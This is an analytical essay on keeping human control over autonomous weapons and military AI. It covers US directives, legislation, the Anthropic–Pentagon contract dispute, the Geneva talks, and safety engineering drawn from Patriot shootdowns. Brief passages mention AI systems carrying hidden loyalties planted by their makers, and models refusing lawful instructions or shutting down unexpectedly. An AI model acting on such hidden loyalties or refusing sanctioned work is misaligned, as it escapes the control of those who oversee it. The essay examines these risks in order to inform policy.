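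Automation can increase the number of people in a force who influence an attack while reducing the number who can refuse to carry it out. Hundreds of programmers may shape how a drone recognises targets, but they finish their work months before anyone gives the order and won't know about it when it comes, so they can't refuse it. The coup argument depends on how many people can refuse.

De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) supports dividing control among separate forces. She found that coups were more likely to fail where rulers kept armed units outside the regular military. But creating such a unit made coup attempts more likely in the short term, because the army resented the rival. Davidson and colleagues propose a similar division for autonomous weapons, in which officers at each level would command only small groups of them, so that a general could reach a large force only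 through human subordinates. They also suggest requiring several people to approve orders to a large group, and possibly letting a court veto them. There may not be time for these checks in missile defence, but a planned operation against a country's own capital should never need to be fast.

### Is a supplier with an off switch a check?

Companies now write much of the software that weapons and headquarters depend on, and some can restrict it or switch it off. Arms makers seldom had that power, since they could not disable a rifle, for example, after selling it.

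Davidson and colleagues see some value in letting suppliers restrict how their software is used. They propose contracts that let companies and governments each veto especially dangerous uses, and point out that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. If a leader ordered an automated force against the legislature, a company that withdrew its software might prevent the attack, as KGB officers helped to do in 1991 when they refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

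They also think company leaders are the most likely source of hidden loyalties in AI systems. So the person best placed to stop an abuse would also be well placed to commit one. A supplier could also help a coup by turning off only the weapons of units defending the government.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, used this power in 2022 when he refused a Ukrainian request to activate the company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not the decision was wise, no voter, court or commander had given him the authority to make it. SpaceX's reported restriction of Ukrainian users in November 2026 raised the same problem. Musk and Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, now also help to direct a Pentagon study of future warfare. Although it is only a study, their role makes them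 less independent of the people they might one day have to refuse.

When and how the supplier acts matters a great deal. If a company declines in advance to provide software for a certain use, in a contract that lawmakers can read, the government can still argue, use another supplier or change the law. The company is then more like a soldier who says before an operation that some orders are off limits. But if a company can shut down weapons in the middle of a battle, it can make a military decision that nobody can review in time. That power gives it a share of command over the weapons, even if it can only stop them.

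When a supplier publicly refuses, the government can turn to someone more willing, as China's did in Beijing in 1989. Buying from several suppliers makes it easier to replace one that objects, but also keeps any single company from disabling or secretly controlling the whole force. Davidson and colleagues favour several suppliers for that reason. The president's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, also sets terms for suppliers. Terms that guarantee the government uninterrupted use would remove the supplier's power to cut off that use and would not replace it with another check.

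## What do laws and policies require?

Suppliers can set private limits on military use of their AI through contract terms, but in 2026 the US government moved to end such limits. Public limits come from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, acts of Congress and the international laws of war. None of these requires a person to approve every attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The core rule of the 2023 directive is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Much of the rest concerns how the Department of Defense should check a weapon before troops get it.

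Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and they must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get the operator's input before continuing. Later changes require more tests to check that they have not weakened critical safety features and to identify any new "operating state" of the system. Identifying new states is practical for conventional software with a limited set of modes, but much harder for a learned image classifier, which has no list of modes to compare before and after retraining.

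Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the same officials must approve again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They have to verify, for example, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

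Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks by equipment such as missiles;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

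The second exemption seems to cover the automatic modes of air defences like Aegis and Patriot. Commanders have used these weapons for decades, so treating them as new might achieve little. But they were also used in the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024. Exempt weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests and a legal review.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The testing requirements still apply, but the senior officials no longer verify that the testing was good enough. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* reports that the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers of the directive, including the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

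### Why the directive allows attacks that nobody approved

Suppose a destroyer's captain expects cruise missiles from the east. The captain confirms that no friendly aircraft are due, then switches on automatic engagement for 20 minutes, limited to fast, low-flying objects in the eastern sector. The ship shoots down four missiles without anyone approving the individual shots. The captain still exercised judgement by choosing when, where and against what the ship would fire. The same settings would be much harder to justify in a strait full of airliners and friendly jets, which is why the directive requires an "appropriate" level of judgement instead of a fixed one.

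The directive's structure supports this reading, since a procedure for approving autonomous weapons would be pointless if a person had to approve each attack. The core rule also concerns design, requiring engineers to build weapons that *allow* judgement. A separate clause requires the people who use the weapons to take "appropriate care" and obey the laws of war. Neither specifies who must approve which target.

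The flexibility is useful because a fixed approval requirement would prevent some defences against fast missiles. But it also means two officials can disagree about what is appropriate without either breaking the rule. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

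In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on September 3, apparently without a published revision. The memorandum also calls for a yearly review and a classified annex, so part of the new policy may be secret. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. The procedures are probably at greater risk, because a revision could shorten the tests or drop the senior review without changing any definition.

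The memorandum requires AI adopted for national security to be reliable, robust, "steerable" and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Because it covers all AI adopted for national security, it applies to the decision-support systems that the directive leaves out. But it doesn't specify how well a system must perform to meet these requirements. Officials had until early October to submit standard test methods for review, and some of these methods may stay classified.

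Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against these policies. Exceptions can last up to a year.

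The rule against unapproved changes is good for safety, because a supplier that quietly replaced a model would make the earlier test results unreliable.

A week after the memorandum, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) sent the defense secretary six questions about the update. Gallego asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on recommendations from decision-support systems. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility that an adversary would trick an autonomous weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would expel US forces. Other questions covered briefing allies and whether the Pentagon's autonomous-warfare group had staff dedicated to civilian harm.

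The question about deliberate tricks is useful because it changes what testers have to look for. An enemy trying to trick the weapon needs to find only one situation in which it attacks the wrong thing, and can search for months.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can change a statute. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds some content to it. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to:

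- let human operators supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be one of the draft's most useful parts. The Patriot's identification equipment had failed in exercises, and if someone had collected all those failures in one place, somebody might have acted before the shootdowns of 2003.

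The draft would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive enemies. The administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

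The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also borrows from the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human judgment in the use of force. The Republican majority accepted the text into the draft.

The House passed its own version of the defence bill on July 22. On December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones and changes to an alternative route for testing some programmes. Negotiators often drop or soften a committee's provisions, so the June draft is better evidence of what senators from both parties would accept than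 of what the law will require.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and that on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. The company refused on February 26, two days before the war with Iran began. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

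Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon says that a company's restrictions could compromise military operations. President Trump and Hegseth also accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which the company denies.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were both talking about reliability, but Anthropic was worried about software that attacks when it shouldn't, and the Pentagon about software that stops when it is needed. Nuclear command has the same "always/never" problem. Testers could measure both failures for a particular task by counting how often a model misidentifies a target and how often it refuses a lawful instruction. A low rate of one would not make up for a high rate of the other.

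The Pentagon has a good argument that the government should decide how the military uses a supplier's software, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But what counts as lawful can change. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main policy on them is a directive that the Pentagon can revise or waive. A supplier that accepts any lawful use therefore also accepts uses that become permissible after it signs.

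Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation under a different law and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority called that designation reasonable and cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The judges considered only whether the secretary had enough support for calling Claude a risk, so their ruling doesn't settle whether AI is ready to control weapons.

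Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice the law requires. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

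### When does an update make a weapon new?

The laws of war apply to every weapon, whatever its software. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. People bear these duties even when software proposes the strike.

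Article 36 of the same treaty requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Each government does its own review and need not publish it. Only a minority of countries are known to have a regular review procedure. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means of warfare.

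Weapons reviewers traditionally examined a finished object, such as a new bullet, that would stay the same for decades. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an essay on improving weapons reviews, starts from the familiar point that battlefield technology now changes too fast for militaries to keep up. If a drone's software changes every week and a legal review takes two months, reviewing every version would mean having about nine reviews under way at any time, most of them for trivial changes.

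Reviewing only changes of purpose, however, would miss other important changes. Suppose a drone that attacks armoured vehicles mistakes 1 bus in 10,000 for one. Its developers retrain the software to recognise a new enemy vehicle, and the error rate for buses rises to 1 in 100. The drone's purpose is the same, but a lawyer who approved it because it could tell buses from armoured vehicles could no longer rely on that reason.

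The US directive requires legal reviews for modifications as well as for new weapons. It also requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take the weapon outside its earlier approval. Whether a change needs senior review therefore depends largely on how narrowly officials wrote that approval. If they approved attacks on armoured vehicles in open desert, with a stated maximum error rate, moving the weapon to a city or exceeding that rate would clearly require a new review. Almost no update would require one if they had approved attacks on "military vehicles" in general.

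### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want a stricter standard called "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, introduced the phrase in 2013. It argued that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who just presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt does not have enough control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two tests. The system's behaviour should respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an attack, and the result should be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

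The phrase "meaningful human control" is useful because it excludes token approval. One objection is that "meaningful" has no agreed definition. A strict reading could ban the automatic ship defences that many navies already use, while a loose one could permit nearly any system that a person switched on. The word "appropriate" in the American wording has the same weakness, so the objection is not a reason to prefer that wording.

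The United States made a better objection in a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva. It said that an operator may control every function of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, for example by reflexively approving whatever the weapon recommends, and that automated guidance can sometimes carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual control. Both points are right. The captain of the Vincennes illustrates the first, since he controlled the missiles but misunderstood the target. But these are reasons to ask for judgement as well as control, because a commander who judges a target correctly may still need to stop the attack when a civilian approaches the target.

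### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. They did not settle whether the agreement would be binding. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 extended the talks to 2028 but gave negotiators no mandate to write a treaty.

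Austria, many countries in Latin America and Africa, the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross support a treaty. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those that target people. It would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation, and require that a person can step in and switch them off in time. Supporters point out that the same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

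Russia has argued that the existing laws of war are enough, that a ban on autonomous weapons would be premature, and that each country should decide for itself how to keep control. The United States has also opposed a new treaty and preferred voluntary commitments, such as a 2023 declaration on responsible military AI that dozens of countries endorsed. In late 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 countries backed.

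The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a treaty there. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An agreement without the main producers could still influence what other armies buy, though it would probably not limit how a major war is fought.

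China's position looks closer to a ban than it is. It has said since 2018 that it supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a 2022 paper it listed five features of an "unacceptable" weapon:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes at any point in its operation.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately.
5. It can learn and extend its own functions beyond what people expect.

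The ban seems to cover only weapons that meet all five criteria. A drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would stay legal. Few generals would want a weapon that met all five. US policy does not prohibit any such category, but the US has published a procedure for approving individual weapons, and China has published nothing comparable. In November 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

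### The rules and the four conditions

The American rules deal unevenly with the four conditions for control:

| Condition | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's June draft | What an inspector could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Clear displays; data that staff can audit and explain | Monitoring data; records of targeting logic | Share of planted wrong labels that crews reject |
| Time | No minimum; supervised weapons must allow intervention before "unacceptable" damage | No minimum in published summaries | Seconds between the alert and the last moment to stop |
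| Authority | Assigns responsibility, but gives operators no express power to refuse | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Written orders, and what followed past refusals |
| Means to stop | Procedures to switch functions off; ability to disengage AI that misbehaves | A way to intervene or end an attack; manual fail-safe | Share of stop commands that work, including under jamming |

Time is the easiest of the four to measure, but the rules cover it least. A battery's logs would show whether its crew usually had 120 seconds or 3 seconds. A stop command is nearly as easy to check, because testers can send one at random moments during trial flights and count how many drones turn away. Neither the directive nor published accounts of the Senate draft give a number that a weapon must reach.

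A crew's understanding is harder to measure. An inspector could insert 20 wrong labels into a simulated shift and count how many the crew rejects. A crew that did no better than the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment would reject 7 and approve attacks on the other 13. This can happen even when the display meets every requirement for clarity, so checking the design can't replace testing the crew.

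Authority is the hardest to inspect, because written orders may allow a refusal that everyone knows will harm an officer's career. A record without refusals is also ambiguous. If the software is wrong 1 percent of the time and the staff approve all 2,000 of its recommendations, they have approved about 20 mistakes. But if it is wrong only once in 100,000 recommendations, a careful staff might also approve all 2,000. An inspector needs a separate estimate of the error rate to distinguish these cases.

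Such inspections are realistic only inside a country's own armed forces. A foreign inspector enforcing a treaty would see the same drone whether or not its software waits for approval, and the country could change the setting after the inspector left. Sealed logs might help, but a government would have to let outsiders read the records of its attacks.

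## Which design and operating measures keep human control effective?

The US directive and the Senate draft call for ways to step in and end an attack, but engineers and commanders have to work out what that means for a particular weapon. A sensible start is to list the ways a command could cause harm before choosing safeguards.

### Working backwards from the harm

Leveson calls her method for this System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The analysts who found several routes to an unwanted "Fire Enable" command in 2005 were using an early version. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

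1. List the losses to prevent, such as the death of a friendly pilot, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to mistime it or, if it lasts for a while, to end it at the wrong moment.
4. Work out why each of these could happen. An operator may have misread a display, for example, or the software may have used an old position.

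Designers can then turn each dangerous case into a requirement that rules it out. For example, if it is dangerous for an aircraft's automatic brake to act during take-off, the requirement is that it must not do so.

The table applies this to the invented missile battery that guards an airfield. "Fire" here means permission to shoot that lasts until someone withdraws it.

| How "fire" causes harm | Example | Possible cause | Design requirement |
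|---|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The battery shoots at a friendly jet with a broken transponder | The software counts a missing IFF reply as evidence of hostility | No "hostile" label without positive evidence from a second source |
| Not given when needed | A cruise missile hits the airfield while the launcher waits for approval | The link to the operator has failed and nobody has noticed | A lost link must show within a second, and the commander must choose beforehand what the launcher then does |
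| Given too late | The interceptor hits the missile so close that debris falls on the base | The operator had to search several menus for the evidence | The evidence and the seconds remaining must appear beside the label |
| Not withdrawn in time | The crew recognises a friendly jet, but the launcher fires a second interceptor | The order to stop did not get through | Permission must lapse unless the crew keeps renewing it |

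The first two requirements conflict, since the surest way to avoid hitting a friendly jet is never to fire. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, set aside the case of a missing "Fire Enable" because they were examining the hazard of an unwanted launch. That is reasonable in a narrow safety review, but designers who considered only that hazard could produce a battery that fails to fire when it is needed for defense.

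Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others did and many more, at lower cost. This is weak evidence, because Leveson invented the method and the handbook leaves out references. They also say STPA's four categories of dangerous command are provably complete. That may be true, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous. STPA also doesn't estimate how often failures will happen, so it can guide testing but not replace it.

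The method has the advantage of covering people as well as machines. Pereira and colleagues give the example of a headquarters that ends a control too soon by cutting the training that operators need to prevent an unwanted launch.

### Limits on area, time and type of target

A commander can restrict where, for how long and against what a weapon may act. For example, a drone that hunts armoured vehicles might mistake 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target. If it searches a square 10 kilometres on each side and passes 500 civilian vehicles before finding a target, the chance that it attacks one of them is about 39 percent. In a square 2 kilometres on each side, with the same density of traffic, it passes 20 and the chance falls to 2 percent. But an armoured vehicle driving from the centre at 30 kilometres an hour can leave the small square in 2 minutes, while leaving the large one takes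 10.

A time limit has a similar effect, because a drone that searches longer passes more bystanders, and the commander's knowledge of the area becomes more outdated.

The accidental shootdown of a Tornado by a Patriot battery in 2003 supports limits on target type. In an MIT thesis that analyses the accident using Leveson's approach, McCarthy notes that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world. The British inquiry wanted them narrowed to the missiles crews could expect in that war. The crew could have typed in narrower criteria, but battalion headquarters never told them to. Narrower criteria might still have matched the Tornado's steep dive, and they would fail to recognise any missile the planners had not expected.

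McCarthy also recommends safe-passage corridors, routes where batteries expect friendly aircraft. The Tornado had stayed high until the last moment and then dived towards the runway, and the airfield's approach rules did not account for the Patriot nearby. A fixed, gentler approach would have looked less like a missile, but enemy gunners could have predicted it more easily.

### Holding fire by default

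Engineers have to decide what a weapon does when its communications link or its identification friend or foe (IFF) system fails. Holding fire protects friendly aircraft and civilians but can leave a base undefended, so the best default depends on what an unidentified object probably is and how many people would die if the weapon wrongly fired or wrongly held fire.

If an unidentified object is either a missile that would kill 10 people on average or a friendly jet carrying 2, the decision to fire depends on the probability *p* that it is a missile. Holding fire leads to 10*p* deaths on average, and firing leads to 2(1 − *p*). Firing is better when *p* is above 2/12, about 17 percent. If the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people on board, *p* has to be above 290/300, about 97 percent. This calculation counts only deaths and assumes that every shot hits. Over Iraq in 2003, there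 were thousands of friendly flights for each missile, so a missing IFF reply alone would not have justified estimating *p* at even 17 percent.

A link may fail because a radio has broken, which is no evidence of an attack, or because an enemy is jamming it just before one. If the crew can tell jamming from a breakdown, the commander can set a different default response for each.

The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Commanders knew this but let it operate to protect troops in Kuwait. The battery could identify friendly aircraft only by encrypted IFF, because nobody had loaded the codes for a second mode. McCarthy recommends setting minimum conditions for a battery to operate alone, such as having every IFF mode working. That seems better than making every isolated battery hold fire.

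A software lock meant to prevent accidents can also cause them. Some aircraft software locks the thrust reversers until sensors indicate that the plane has landed, so that pilots cannot use them in the air. Leveson and Thomas describe a plane whose wheels slid on a very wet runway and whose sensors did not register the landing. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

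### A separate channel that can only block

A launcher can have a safety channel, separate from the fire-control software, that can block a launch but never order one. The channel can be a simple circuit or a very short program, small enough to verify formally.

Leveson credits the absence of accidental nuclear detonations to simple mechanical safeguards based on three principles. Isolation keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. Incompatibility requires an arming signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Inoperability ensures that a fire or crash disables the bomb before it destroys the safeguards. Leveson mentions the bomber crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968, neither of which caused a nuclear explosion. American engineers developed the full scheme only after those crashes, so the absence of accidental detonations since then is better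 evidence for it.

The separation has to include the power supply. When a lithium-ion battery malfunctioned on an aircraft in 2013, fans and valves should have carried the smoke away from the cabin, but the malfunction had also cut power to the valves. Pereira and colleagues give a similar example for weapons, in which the launch station cuts power to an interceptor's computer before the computer has finished making the missile safe.

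Separate channels can also deliver "fire" and "stop" in the wrong order. Engineers can avoid this by making permission expire, so the launcher can fire only if it has recently received a new permission signal. After the signal stops, a launcher that fires every 5 seconds can release at most one more missile if permission lasts 2 seconds, or about six if it lasts 30 seconds. The longer period does, however, keep short interruptions in the signal from preventing the launcher from firing.

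Several people can each have the power to block a launch. Leveson and Thomas note that this saves time because nobody has to go through a chain of command, but that each person may assume someone else has acted. Giving more people this power also causes more needless stops. If ten people each wrongly block 1 percent of engagements, independently, the battery loses about 10 percent of them. An intruder who stole one of their accounts could leave the airfield undefended by blocking launches, but could not start an attack.

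### Caps on the number of attacks per order

If each order is capped at 20 drones, a fault shared by 1,000 drones can cause at most 20 wrongful attacks before someone has a chance to notice. But launching all 1,000 takes 50 orders, and if staff spend 10 minutes checking the results of each group, the operation lasts more than eight hours. A defence that can shoot down 30 drones at a time would also defeat every group of 20, though 1,000 drones at once would overwhelm it. Caps therefore suit a series of attacks on fixed sites much better than a mass attack.

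At Knight Capital, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades. A separate limit of 100 trades per order would have capped the total at 21,200.

### The age and source of the data

Showing the age of each piece of evidence takes little effort. If 3 percent of buildings change their use each year, about 19 percent of seven-year-old descriptions are wrong (1 − 0.97⁷). A jet flying at 300 metres per second is 3 kilometres from its last recorded position after 10 seconds. The display therefore needs to show age in years for a building and in seconds for an aircraft.

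The reports on the Minab school suggest that a warning alone is not enough, because commanders bypassed the alerts about old intelligence. A stronger design would lock the "approve" button until someone had examined a recent image. But if every target had this lock, hurried staff would probably learn to click through it.

Crews also need to know when their equipment last worked. The Tornado's IFF was set up to report faults, but investigators found that a failed power supply would have produced no warning. A display showing the time of the last successful reply could help crews notice a failure even if the equipment didn't report it.

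An IFF check, like a second reviewer, needs a separate source of information. McCarthy points out that if the ground crew tests a plane with the codes they have just loaded, they learn that the equipment works but not that the codes are right. Adding a second reviewer takes more time and leads the force to reject more valid targets. If each reviewer independently rejects 5 percent of valid targets by mistake and both have to approve, together they reject nearly 10 percent.

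### What an enemy could exploit

| Measure | How an enemy could exploit it | How much time it needs during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and type | Leave the area, wait, or use a weapon outside the criteria | None, if set beforehand |
| Holding fire when a link or IFF fails | Jam the link, then attack | None |
| Separate blocking channel | Jam it or steal an account | Enough for a person to notice the mistake |
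| Cap on attacks per order | Send more weapons than one order can answer | Minutes between groups |
| Showing the age of data | Move equipment just after a satellite passes | None to show the age; hours or more to get a new image |
| Two reviewers with separate data | Plant matching evidence in both sources | Usually minutes |

Jamming is the most serious of these problems. If an air-defence battery holds fire whenever its link is down, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. A cable between the crew and the launcher helps when the battery stays in one place. The commander can also allow automatic fire for a few minutes after the link is lost, limited to fast, low objects coming from a direction where no friendly aircraft are expected. The enemy then gains less by jamming, and friendly aircraft keep some protection.

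It is harder to decide what an attack drone should do when it loses its link. Aborting an attack costs only a $480 drone, but if every drone aborted when it lost its link, jamming would stop every attack. Armies bought guidance modules to prevent that. In the last few hundred metres, a drone without a cable can follow only the limits that someone set before the link failed.

### What the Army changed after 2003

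In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine how crews had performed in the Patriot shootdowns. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the laboratory's two main recommendations were to redesign the automation so that soldiers make the final decision to fire, and to develop more expert crews. Existing training relied on drills, which do little to prepare people for confusing situations.

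The Army acted on the first recommendation. Some units had been putting their launchers on standby to prevent automatic launches and get a second look at each target. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), the Army then added a setting called Weapon Safe, which puts a human in the loop by requiring operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. The Army also tested a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat centre of an Aegis cruiser, because officials no longer thought two people in a van were enough.

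Progress on crew skill was much slower. In a later test of corrected Patriot software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had been poorly trained, so it is hard to tell how much the new software and command post helped. The laboratory then tried a course of repeated practice with expert instructors and got good results. Units were able to buy the equipment for the course, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the researchers considered more important. The Army also kept moving soldiers to new posts, although a Patriot operator needs several years to become competent. By 2011 the Pentagon's testing chief had found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

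Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much in 2003, because they had so little time and information. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. Hawley puts it at less than 10 seconds, which would strengthen Ding's point. Weapon Safe might have saved the Tornado if the operators had hesitated, but operators trained to trust the label would probably have consented. Skill could have helped more before the engagement, when an expert crew might have asked for narrower missile criteria or the missing IFF codes.

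Hawley also found that Patriot's developers assumed crews would make up for known errors in the software's labels, and that no test had checked whether they did. A consent button depends on the same assumption, so testers should measure how often crews reject wrong labels before anyone relies on the button.

### Users and programmers working together

Ding argues that early contact with users would prevent many such faults. He cites the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when more than 120,000 people left by air. The US Air Force scheduled flights with a program from Kessel Run, its own software unit. As the operation grew to 2,627 flights, the program started having trouble loading. Within 12 hours, programmers had added computing capacity and fitted the missions into a more compact display. They could test changes on a separate copy first, and liaison officers told them what users needed.

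Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that the likely harm was smaller than in his other cases. A mistake might have sent a plane up without a tanker to refuel it, forcing it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. He also thinks continuous updating may not suit nuclear command. Some of the account comes from people who worked at Kessel Run, and no team using older methods faced the same emergency for comparison.

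The more important difference for weapons is that Kessel Run's users could see the fault, because the program would not load properly. A wrong label on an aircraft looks just like a correct one, so a crew may have nothing to report until after a shootdown.

Developing software in quick cycles with users works best for displays, menus and alerts, where crews can often see what is wrong. Leveson's approach of settling the requirements first is safer for code that can release a weapon. A separate channel that can block a launch makes it easier to combine the two approaches, because programmers can improve the display without changing that channel.
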